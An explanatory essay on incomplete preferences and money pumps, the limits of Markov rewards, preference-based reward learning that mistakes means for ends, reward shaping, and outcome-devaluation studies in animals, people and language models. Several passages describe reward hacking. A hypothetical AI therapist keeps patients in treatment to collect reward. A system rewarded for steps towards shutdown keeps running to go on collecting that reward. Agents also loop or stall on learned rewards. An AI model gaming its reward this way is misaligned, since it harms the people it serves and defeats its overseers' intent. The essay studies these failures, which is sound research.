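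Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday. A travel company offers to swap it for the painting course, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer the holiday. The company then offers to swap the course for the six-day holiday, and she accepts again, since she doesn't prefer the course. She has lost a day at the beach and gained nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

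The same pattern can arise without any trading. In John Broome's example, God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Staying at home is better than turning back at the foot of the mountain, because by then the journey has damaged Isaac's trust. But Abraham can't rank either of these against obeying. He could therefore reasonably set out and then reasonably turn back, ending up worse off than if he had stayed at home.

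Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the usual theorems don't rule out agents like Kay, and proposes a rule that would protect her. She should never choose anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. Kay has given up seven days at the beach, so she may not accept six, and she keeps the painting course. This doesn't require her to act against her preferences, because she never preferred the six-day holiday to the course. The academic with cyclic preferences couldn't be protected this way without acting against their preferences, because they preferred each of the dean's offers. Michael Bratman's theory of planning would help Abraham in a similar way. On this theory, an agent should stick to a plan it has adopted as long as there is nothing wrong with the plan.

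Thornley also argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose it turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. If it considered both worse than X, it should have taken X. So at least one of them, say Z, is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule allows only Z. The agent can't prefer Y to Z, because transitivity would then make Z worse than X.

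An agent that doesn't know what is coming can still end up with less than it turned down. This happens to Kay if the school cancels the painting course and only the six-day holiday is left. But we can blame her lack of information rather than her preferences.

Sami Petersen has proved a more general result about agents that compare whole plans. Such an agent starts on a plan that no other available plan beats, and later continues only in ways that belong to such a plan. It never follows a dominated strategy, even though its preferences remain incomplete.

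### Replies to Thornley

Thornley's rule violates Hammond's consistency condition. When Kay has the painting course, she may exchange it for six days at the beach if she never had the chance of a seven-day holiday, but not if she turned one down, even though her options from then on are the same in both cases.

If Kay looks only ahead, she violates consequentialism instead. Suppose she must first take or leave the seven-day holiday and, if she leaves it, choose between the course and the six-day holiday. Both are acceptable at the second step, so she may end up with six days. Now suppose she must first take or leave the course and, if she leaves it, choose between the two holidays. She will then always choose seven days. Both trees offer the same three results, but her choices can lead to six days only in the first. She could avoid this by always taking the seven-day holiday at the start,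 but then she would be treating it as better than the course.

In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond argues that anyone who avoids predictable regret must have complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. But completeness comes directly from Hammond's definitions. One option counts as at least as good as another if the agent wouldn't regret choosing it from the pair, and Hammond assumes that every menu contains at least one option the agent wouldn't regret. By these definitions, Kay is indifferent between the course and each holiday, and since she also prefers one holiday to the other, her preferences are not transitive. A commenter on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post summarising Hammond's earlier theorems, objects that such results show only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as complete,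 not whether someone comparing their options should have complete preferences.

Gustafsson, like Hammond, assumes that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on what lies ahead. If so, Kay may rationally make each exchange, although together they leave her worse off. If the whole sequence is irrational, something must be wrong with the preferences that permitted it. The argument is good if the assumption holds, but Thornley's rule is a reason to doubt that assumption, since an agent that remembers what it turned down can avoid the loss without giving anything up.

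Thornley adds that the argument about AI needs a conclusion about what advanced systems will actually do, whereas Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's theorem involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses but constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they don't apply to Kay. Thornley seems right that none of these results shows that a capable agent will have complete preferences.

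Wentworth makes the related point that the standard arguments assume an agent with no internal state. Such an agent's choices depend only on what it has now and what is on offer, so it can't follow Thornley's rule, which requires remembering past offers. It can still avoid the money pump by refusing every exchange between things it can't rank. If offered a swap between the painting course and the holiday, it keeps whichever it started with.

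No utility function over the three bookings fits this cautious agent. It trades the six-day holiday (A) for the seven-day one (A+), but keeps A when offered the course (B), and keeps B when offered A+. A utility function would therefore need u(A+) > u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(A+), which is impossible. A utility function over histories can fit the agent's behaviour, as it can fit any behaviour.

Wentworth and Lorell have also argued that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to make them more complete. We can think of Kay as a committee of two members, one who cares about her family and one who cares about painting. The committee accepts a change only if neither member objects. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two offers Kay gets tomorrow. With one offer, the family member gains 10 and the painting member loses 1. With the other, the painting member gains 10 and the family member loses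 1. If each member vetoes any offer that makes them worse off, Kay turns down whichever offer comes, and neither member gains anything. If they agree tonight to accept either offer, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Both members prefer this plan, so Kay does too.

This seems a better objection than the money pump, because it appeals only to preferences Kay has. If she compares whole plans, she will choose to accept either offer, and will then act tomorrow as if she could weigh painting against her family. So comparing plans protects incomplete preferences from money pumps but also gives an agent reasons to fill in some of the gaps. The agent need not fill them all, since the agreement about tomorrow's offers doesn't determine whether Kay should prefer the painting course to seven days at the beach.

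### Policies that no reward can pick out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask when rewards can tell an agent which policies are acceptable. They consider Markov rewards, which can depend on the current step but not on earlier ones. The reward must give all the acceptable policies the same value from the starting state and every other policy a lower value. They prove that in some environments, no Markov reward can do this for certain sets of policies.

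DeepMind (2021) gives the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose the grid is four rooms in a square. The state is the room the robot is in, and it can leave each room in either direction, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. Only two are acceptable, always going clockwise and always going anticlockwise. If both have the highest possible value, both directions must be best in every room, because each policy takes the robot through every room. But then all 16 policies have the highest possible value, including one in which the robot shuttles between two rooms forever.

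*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general result that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if we can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. A reward therefore can't make what the agent should do in one state depend on what it does in another.

Abel and colleagues also try a looser standard, which lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Suppose someone can exercise every morning and every evening, and should do at least one. If exercising twice, only in the morning and only in the evening are all equally good, then never exercising must be just as good. But if each session earns a reward of 1, exercising twice is best, once is next and never is worst, which meets the looser standard. The looser standard doesn't help with the robot, though. If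 going anticlockwise were worse than the best policy, the robot could improve on it by changing direction in one particular room, so an unacceptable policy would beat an acceptable one.

Abel and colleagues checked random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They sampled 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of the sets, so the failures aren't confined to specially constructed examples. Rewards could express fewer sets as the acceptable policies became less alike.

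Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state can solve a problem of this kind. If the state includes the direction of the robot's last step, a penalty for reversing is enough. Another option is to use several reward functions at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that these can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

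More memory doesn't help when the only acceptable policy is random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only optimal policy. A utility function over histories has the same limitation, because the expected utility of a random policy is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. Randomising is useful when an opponent can predict the agent's policy, as the driver predicts the hitchhiker's.

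### Goals or policies?

A policy gives an agent's action in every situation, but in practice nobody can list every situation. We have to guess the agent's other actions from a short description, and a short list of goals may be a better guide to them than a short list of rules.

In a comment on Tyre's essay, the AI researcher Abram Demski favoured simple goals and beliefs for predicting what people do in unusual situations. Demski still begins by assuming that an agent follows some simple policy, as we might assume that any object behaves regularly, and turns to goals and beliefs only where this assumption leads to bad predictions. For example, we can't predict from the ticket holder's policy for buying train tickets what they will do if a rail strike begins. But if we know that they want to see the friend and believe the coaches are running, we can predict that they will take a coach.

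A rule of conduct such as "never lie" is a very short policy, but a utility function that produced the same behaviour might be very complicated. Demski points out that rules are also easier to copy than calculations about consequences, and people who follow rules are easier to trust because they are more predictable. The hitchhiker needs to be trusted in this way. If we knew only that the hitchhiker wanted to be rescued and to keep their money, we would wrongly predict that they wouldn't pay.

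Another commenter replies that the argument here may rely on the everyday idea of goals and beliefs rather than on utility theory. The everyday idea allows for people who care about following rules and people with goals about their own goals. Demski answers that utility theory is roughly what we get when we try to make the everyday idea precise. Demski also expects that simple utility functions will explain the behaviour of highly capable agents, but is unsure how to argue for this and doesn't think the usual coherence arguments show it. So the prediction needs separate evidence about how such agents behave.

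Another advantage of goals is that we can combine them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Each goal leads the rat to detour on its way to the big cheese. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If we combine the goals first and then plan, the rat collects all three. Similarly, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can work out a new training plan in which the runs get longer only gradually. Averaging a runner's routine with that of someone who avoids injury by not exercising would probably achieve neither goal.

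Policies are hard to combine because each one solves a particular problem and may no longer work when that problem changes. Rewards don't always carry over to new situations either. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a set of acceptable policies has a suitable reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

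## What goes wrong when means are recorded as ends?

Before planning with someone's rewards, developers have to find out what those rewards are. They often infer them from the person's choices, but a choice doesn't show whether someone wants a thing for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

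Watching Alice make the same choice again wouldn't help, since both explanations predict that she will choose vegetables, but offering her a different choice might. If she accepts a healthy ice cream, for example, she probably wasn't eating vegetables for the taste. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites findings that data from several tasks leave less ambiguity about a person's rewards.

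### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short segments of behaviour, such as clips of a robot moving, and a program looks for rewards that would explain their choices. The program gives each segment a score and usually assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

Equal scores give each segment a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about 88%. The most common score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment.

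People also seem to care about where a segment leads. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. In one segment it takes one step into what looks like a dead end, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. The partial returns are −1 and −2, but most people would presumably prefer the second segment. Marklund and Van Roy therefore add the value of the final state to the partial return, and call the total the bootstrapped return.

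Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, but the program assumes they choose by partial return. Someone compares a step from state s to state a with a step from s to state b. Their scores for the two segments are r(s) + V(a) and r(s) + V(b), which differ by V(a) − V(b). The program, which is fitting a reward r̂ for each state, takes the scores to be r̂(s) + r̂(a) and r̂(s) + r̂(b). It can match the person's choices only if

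r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V(a) − V(b)

Marklund and colleagues prove that if there are unlimited comparisons of this kind and they link all the states together, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. For example, if the concert fan makes the comparisons, the program will record that holding a ticket is worth 6 more than not holding one, as though the fan wanted tickets for their own sake.

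### The three-state example

With longer segments, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates the two if, for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1,

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V

The number β is the degree of conflation. The constants c and k are included because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward.

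Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example in which a little conflation of means and ends is disastrous, though one might expect it to do little harm or even to help by encouraging the agent to work as a person would. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε on each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where the reward is M. After one step at the goal, it returns to the common state.

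Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Its total reward is 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. The worst policy is to go to the intermediate state and stay there, which gives a reward of −1 per step.

Now suppose the learned reward assigns 1 to the intermediate state and is otherwise correct. Under this learned reward, staying there earns 1 per step, while always moving on earns an average of only (1 + 20)/102, about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. Any assigned value above 20/101, about 0.20, has this effect. The goal is still worth far more per visit, but no policy can spend more than one step in 102 at the goal.

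We need the value of each state to see how much conflation this takes. Because the agent never stops, its total reward has no limit, so Marklund and colleagues use relative value, which adds up how far each step's reward exceeds the best long-run average. Reaching the intermediate state saves an average wait of 100 steps, each worth about 0.186, so its relative value is 18.63 higher than the common state's.

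| State | True reward | Relative value | Learned reward if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

With 10% conflation, the learned reward for the goal is almost exactly right, but the reward for the intermediate state has changed from −1 to +0.96, which is enough to trap the agent. The threshold for trapping the agent is about 6.1% conflation, and it would be about 1.1% if M were 1,000.

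Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any minimum degree of conflation β above zero, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1 per step in this example once M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², which for 10% conflation is an M above 900. The agent can go wrong under much less extreme conditions.

They also consider a program that learns only from single steps and so records only value. The agent then earns −1 per step whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the program fails in nearly every case where there is something to gain.

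### Which environments are fragile?

According to Marklund and colleagues, the example is fragile because the agent cannot visit a state with a high reward often, but can easily make frequent visits to a state with a high value and a reward well below average.

Some video games have both features. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can't repeat it, but it can stand on the ladder for any length of time. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from a 2018 study that was trained on a learned reward and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

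They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. An AI that learned its reward function from human therapists' choices might be rewarded for the short abstentions themselves. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by asking for one-minute abstentions forever. Similarly, if people want a system to shut down, a learned reward function may reward it for steps towards shutdown, and the system can keep collecting that reward only while it is running.

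The theorems cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The agent's behavior also depends on its time horizon. If the agent in the example has a discount factor of 0.9 per step and the intermediate state has a credit of 1, staying is worth 10 and always moving on is worth about 20.4. The agent therefore moves on, because it gives little weight to the long wait after the goal.

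### Paying for progress

Designers often reward means on purpose, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may take a long time to find it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes researchers who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

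Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress that avoids this. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gets paid for improving its position and pays the same amount back if it loses ground.

Klassen gives an example without discounting, in which each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If we add 3 for each move towards the goal and nothing for moves away, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and the agent can repeat them forever. We can instead give successive positions towards the goal potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3, so the two steps earn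 −2 in total, as they did before we added anything.

Without discounting, staying put earns Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. With discounting, the added reward for staying is (γ − 1) · Φ(s), which is a cost if the potential is positive and a gain if it is negative. This doesn't affect the best policy, because the added rewards always have the same total. Over a history that starts in s₀ and reaches sₙ after n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

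γⁿ · Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches 0 as the history continues, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every action available in s₀ therefore loses the same amount of value, so their ranking stays the same. Without discounting, the result holds if every policy eventually ends the task and the final state has potential 0. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to every policy, so policies that were nearly best remain nearly best.

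Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that an added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments. The idea itself is older, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

We can try this on the three-state example, using the relative values as potentials. An agent that stays in the intermediate state gets −1 + 18.63 − 18.63 = −1, as it should. If it moves on, it gets −1 + 19.81 − 18.63, or about 0.19. The step from the goal back to the common state earns 20 − 19.81, also about 0.19, and each attempt to leave the common state earns the same on average. The agent now chooses the right action at every step, although the same values trapped it when we used them as rewards. The long-run average is unchanged, because the added rewards cancel over each round trip.

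### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Whether a program learns something like value or something like a shaped reward depends partly on how people choose. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people judge a segment by its regret, the total value lost by not taking the best available action at each step. The regret of a single action is V(s) − Q(s, a), the negative of its advantage. For example, a car speeding towards a wall has received no penalty yet, while a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape has been penalised for the scrape. Partial return therefore favours the first car, whereas regret favours the second.

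To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge a delivery van's driving on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and usually −1 or −2 for each move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The subjects learned the rules by driving the van, with the rewards shown as dollars. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

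They scored each model by its average prediction error, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so even the better model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of only about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. But among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more, so they weren't judging by partial return alone.

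The researchers then learned rewards from these preferences and tested the resulting policies. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. If anything, this comparison favored partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help it. Without those data, partial return did worse than driving at random.

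### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people choose by regret but a program assumes they choose by partial return, the program will learn advantages and treat them as rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that this is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so the best policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues' method gives the same rewards, on average, when the potential is the value function.

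In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.19, but a program that records value will still reward the agent for being there. The difference arises partly because Marklund and colleagues' program has one number for each state, so it can credit a good position only by rewarding the agent for occupying it. Knox and colleagues' program has a number for each action in each state, so it can penalise staying without penalising the move that led there.

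Learned advantages are never exact, though. If an agent treats them as rewards and doesn't discount, it will go round a loop forever when the advantages of the best actions around it add up to slightly more than 0. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to end the task, even when it would do better to continue. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which agent would do better.

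Knox and colleagues think this helps explain why fine-tuning language models on human preferences works well. Developers usually train the model to give the response with the highest learned score, without adding up scores over later turns of the conversation. That is the right way to use an advantage, even if the developers call it a reward, and it leaves no loops to exploit. Adding up the same scores over a long task would remove this protection.

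### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret also has a weakness, because using it means assuming that people know which actions are best. Suppose the person watching the treasure-hunting robot wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. They will prefer the step to the left. The grid doesn't wrap around, and a program built on the assumption that the person knows this will infer that they want the robot to be on the left.

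Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by learning both a reward function and a value function from the person's choices. The value function reflects the person's beliefs, so the left edge gets a high value but no special reward. Similarly, a program that watches someone choose between chess positions could learn that they expect capturing the queen to help them win, without recording the capture as a goal.

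They prove that any reward and value that fit all of a person's preferences between segments yield the right reward, under two assumptions. The person's preferences over complete futures must fit some reward function, and the person must compare segments by imagining how each would continue. The second assumption also requires the person to expect the effects of any segment to fade eventually, which seems doubtful for a segment that ends in a fatal crash. The choice of comparisons also matters, because if every comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the reward depends only on the state, the reward for that state cancels out. A program can then learn about values from the choices but gets no direct information about rewards, even if it has the right model.

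We could also change how people answer. If people judged by partial return, the usual assumption would be correct and the program would learn rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested showing people each segment's regret or partial return, training them to judge by one of these, and rewording the question. Showing people the numbers and training them both brought their choices close to the intended model. But showing the numbers isn't practical, since it requires already knowing the rewards, and training didn't always carry over to a new task. Rewording the question worked only for some models in some settings.

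Other recent work changes what a program assumes about the people judging. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that an action's worth depends on who will act next. In chess, a sacrifice may be the best move for an expert but a poor one for a beginner who can't follow it up. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that people understand what will follow from the policy they are judging, not that they know the best policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, assuming that people compare a response with a better one they can imagine.

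In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider errors of any kind in a fixed objective that scores outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. The main theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's. This is rarely true, but they argue that a limited ability to generalise wouldn't help much. Their conditions don't mention means and ends. The risk they describe also comes from great competence, whereas the agent in the three-state example only has to compare a few policies.

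One remedy they discuss is to keep updating the objective while the agent works. A designer who saw the agent staying in the intermediate state could lower the reward for being there. But as Marklund and colleagues say of the AI therapist, after a designer corrects the reward for one means, the agent may pursue another.

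## Do animals, people and language models value means as means?

An agent that values something only as a means should lose interest in it once the end is no longer worth having. So we can test a real agent, without knowing its utility function, by making the end worthless to the agent and seeing whether it still pursues the means.

### Spoiling the outcome

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic outcome devaluation experiment in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and got another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the earned pellets and others averse to the free ones by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate those pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any pellets, those averse to the earned pellets pressed less than those averse to the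 free ones.

Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats can't have learned then that it now led to a nasty pellet. They seem to have learned separately that pressing produces this pellet and that this pellet is bad, and then combined the two.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting an animal eat its fill. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had earned two different foods by pressing two levers, one for each food. When they were full of one food, they pressed its lever less, whether or not they had previously had cocaine.

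Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it stops when its outcome loses its worth, and habitual if it continues. Some rats' lever pressing is habitual by this test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for sucrose pellets when they met each of two signals. Lithium chloride then made half of them averse to the pellets. When pressing earned no pellets, the averse rats still pressed as much as the others and favoured the correct lever. They pressed less than the others only once pressing earned pellets again. But in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, the same treatment markedly reduced unrewarded pressing among rats that had not been given amphetamine.

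It is simpler to suppose that the habitual rats relied on an old habit or stored value than that pressing had become an end for them. They would then be like the model-free concert fan, who still values a ticket at 6 after a friend has offered a lift. If pressing was instead worth 3 to the rats in itself, and a pellet was worth 10 to a healthy rat and −5 to an averse one, then a healthy rat that expected a pellet would value pressing at 13, and an averse rat would value it at −2. The healthy rats should therefore have pressed more. We could assume that neither group expected pellets, but then pressing wasn't a means to pellets for either of them.

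People sometimes fail the test too. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned to earn rewards as well as healthy participants did, but more often kept responding for rewards they had been told were now worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which reward. Someone who doesn't know what an action leads to can't revise its value when the outcome changes, so failing the test needn't mean a habit is too strong. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people by training them far longer than necessary, and failed each time.

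### Recalculating and remembering

The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is meant to distinguish people who recalculate values from people who rely on stored ones. A person first goes left or right. Going left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow screen 30% of the time, and going right reverses these odds. On either screen, the person then chooses between two options that may pay money. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains, the chances of payment drift between 25% and 75%, so the person always has something new to learn.

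Suppose someone goes left, lands on yellow against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner will value going left more highly, because it went left before it won. A model-based learner will value yellow more highly, and will then go right, because that usually leads to yellow. For example, if the estimated chance of winning at yellow rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the chance at green stays at 0.5, then

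left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

Researchers therefore look at what people do after winning by an unlikely route. Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies.

Later work has made this result harder to interpret. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based under some conditions. For example, someone could learn the rule "after winning at yellow, go right" and follow it without thinking about where going right leads. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers the possibility that people choose whole sequences of actions. Someone who treats "left, then the top option" as a single action might repeat it after an unlikely win, which looks like model-free learning even if they chose the sequence by planning.

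People also have little reason to plan in this task. In the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning didn't improve performance. Even in the example above, going right instead of left raises the chance of winning by only four percentage points. A person who relies on stored values here may just be saving effort. According to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, researchers have since adapted the task so that people who plan earn more, partly by making each option in the first choice always lead to one particular screen.

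Devaluation and the two-step task both test how people or animals respond when they learn that an outcome's worth has changed. But the train ticket lost its worth because the train left, which changed what the ticket could lead to. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* uses a task by Momennejad and colleagues that tests both kinds of change. After people learn which starting point leads to the better reward, the experimenters change either the rewards or the routes. An agent that remembers where each starting point leads, and looks up what the destination is worth now, will adapt at once to new rewards but not to new routes. Momennejad and colleagues found that people also adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. So an agent can pass a devaluation test and still not notice when a means has stopped working.

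### Means that become ends

Many things that evolved creatures seem to want for their own sake were useful to their ancestors as means. Fear keeps animals out of danger, play gives them practice, and friends help each other survive. Natural selection spread these tendencies because they led to more surviving offspring, but a frightened hare doesn't work out how being caught would affect its number of descendants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the mechanisms that govern human reactions "vicarious selectors". Fear, for example, can act in place of natural selection by stopping an animal at the edge of a cliff before a fall kills it.

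This is a good argument against expecting evolved creatures to have one simple end, such as having offspring. It is weaker evidence that means become ends within an individual, because the hare never had descendants as its end. For stronger evidence, we need cases where someone learns to value a means during their own life.

Friendship seems to be such a case. Someone might get to know a colleague because the colleague helps them with their work, then change jobs and still want to see them. This could be a habit, like the rats' pressing. But if their usual café closes and they find another place to meet, it is more likely that they value the friendship itself. Abel and Ho suggest that being able to combine a goal with new knowledge in this way is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

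Animals can also stay attracted to a cue after the reward it signals has lost its value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* divided 48 rats into those more drawn to a cue for sucrose ("sign trackers") and those more drawn to the place where the sucrose arrived ("goal trackers"). Some of the rats then drank sucrose just before an injection that made them ill, while others had the same sucrose and injections on separate days. The sign trackers' attraction to the cue resisted devaluation, but the goal trackers' attraction to the sucrose's location didn't. The cue may have become attractive in itself, though a stored value would also explain the result.

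Fears can differ in how much they depend on beliefs. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some people received a shock after seeing it, others watched someone else receive one, and the rest were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face in the same way when they saw it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to notice consciously, only the people who had been shocked or had watched still reacted.

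A defender of utility functions can accept that someone who befriends a colleague to get help with work can come to value the friendship for its own sake. The utility function must then assign a value to seeing the friend as well as to getting help with work. If it takes whole histories as inputs, it could have given weight from the start to seeing people with whom one has spent many pleasant afternoons. This reply seems fair, but an observer who knew only what the person wanted when they first met the colleague would have wrongly predicted that the friendship would end with the job.

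We also need to be careful about which wants we write into the utility function. Someone who is afraid of flying may pay for a course to get rid of the fear, which would be strange if avoiding planes were one of their ends. Paying for the course makes more sense if the function gives a negative number to feeling afraid and none to flying.

### Do language models' stated utilities fit together?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for instrumental value in language models. They asked each model many times which of two described states of the world it would prefer, giving the options in both orders, and estimated each state's utility from the answers. Among 500 outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three.

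To test whether models value some states as means, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 short processes, each with two starting states, two final states and a probability of reaching each final state from each starting state. For example, suppose someone who works hard has a 70% chance of promotion and someone who doesn't has a 20% chance. If only the final states matter in themselves, the values of the starting states should be

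V(working hard) = 0.7 · r(promotion) + 0.3 · r(no promotion)

V(not working hard) = 0.2 · r(promotion) + 0.8 · r(no promotion)

where r is the reward for a final state. Suppose a model's stated utilities are 2 for promotion and −1 for no promotion. Utilities of 1.1 for working hard and −0.4 for not working hard would then fit exactly. But if the model gave working hard a utility of 2.5, higher than promotion itself, no choice of rewards would fit all four numbers.

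For each process, the researchers found the rewards that best fitted the model's four utilities and measured the remaining error, which they call the instrumentality loss. This loss was substantially lower for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. As a control, they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This made the losses much higher, so the freedom to choose two rewards for each process doesn't fully explain the good fit.

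Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models treat intermediate states as means to an end. It shows that these models' stated preferences about means and ends fit together, but that could happen without a model working out the worth of a means from the worth of its end. People often write that hard work is worthwhile because it leads to promotion, and a model could give suitable answers by imitating them. More capable models are probably better at this kind of imitation, so the loss should also fall with capability if models are imitating people.

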